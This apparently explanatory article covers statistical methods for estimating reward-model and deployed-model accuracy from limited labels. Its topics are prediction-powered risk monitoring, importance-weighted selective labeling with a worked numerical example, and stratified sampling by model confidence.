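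In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues combine the sequential test with prediction-powered inference. Each batch contains a few labeled pairs and many unlabeled ones, and the corrected estimate replaces the plain average of the labels. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the guesses are, provided the team sets the weight on them before seeing the batch. In tests on images, language model outputs and telecommunications, the method detected harmful shifts sooner than earlier methods with or without labels. One drawback is that the corrected estimates can range from −1 to 2 at full weight, and the bounds have to allow for that wider range, so the method adapts the weight during monitoring.

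### Choosing which pairs to label

Label-free scores can also direct the labeling. If a team labels mostly suspicious pairs, though, the plain average of those labels no longer describes the whole set. The correction is to give each labeled pair a known probability of selection, π, and divide by it:

estimated accuracy = (1/M) × sum of s/π over the labeled pairs

where M is the number of pairs in the whole set. Suppose the team labels half of the 260 new pairs on which its two reward models disagree, and a tenth of the 740 on which they agree. The first model is right on 65 of the 130 disagreements and 45 of the 74 agreements. The plain average is 110/204, or 54%. The corrected figure is (65/0.5 + 45/0.1)/1,000 = 58%, which is the true accuracy.

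Here the selection made the estimate less precise, with a standard error of 4.4 points, against 3.5 for 204 labels chosen at random. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of s within it. The reward model is right about half the time in one group and 61% of the time in the other, so the standard deviations are nearly equal and the team should have sampled both groups at the same rate.

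Selection helps more if the reward model is almost always right in one group. Suppose it is right on 95% of the pairs with large reward gaps and 60% of the rest, and each group is half of the set. Labeling 62 pairs from the first group and 138 from the second gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 for 200 random labels. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated for this, because they only sort the pairs into groups. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the models' stated confidence was miscalibrated on two sets of exam-style questions, but sampling by confidence level still estimated their overall accuracy with little bias.

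The reward model may be less accurate on the high-confidence pairs than it appears, because policy training can produce confident errors. If it were right on only 60% of those pairs too, the same plan's standard error would rise only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.7 points. Labeling none of those pairs would be a serious mistake, because no weighting can correct for pairs that had no chance of being selected.

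A team that wants to find errors rather than measure accuracy has more reason to concentrate on suspicious pairs. It should still label some random pairs for comparison, because choosing by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random in Gleave and Irving's experiment.
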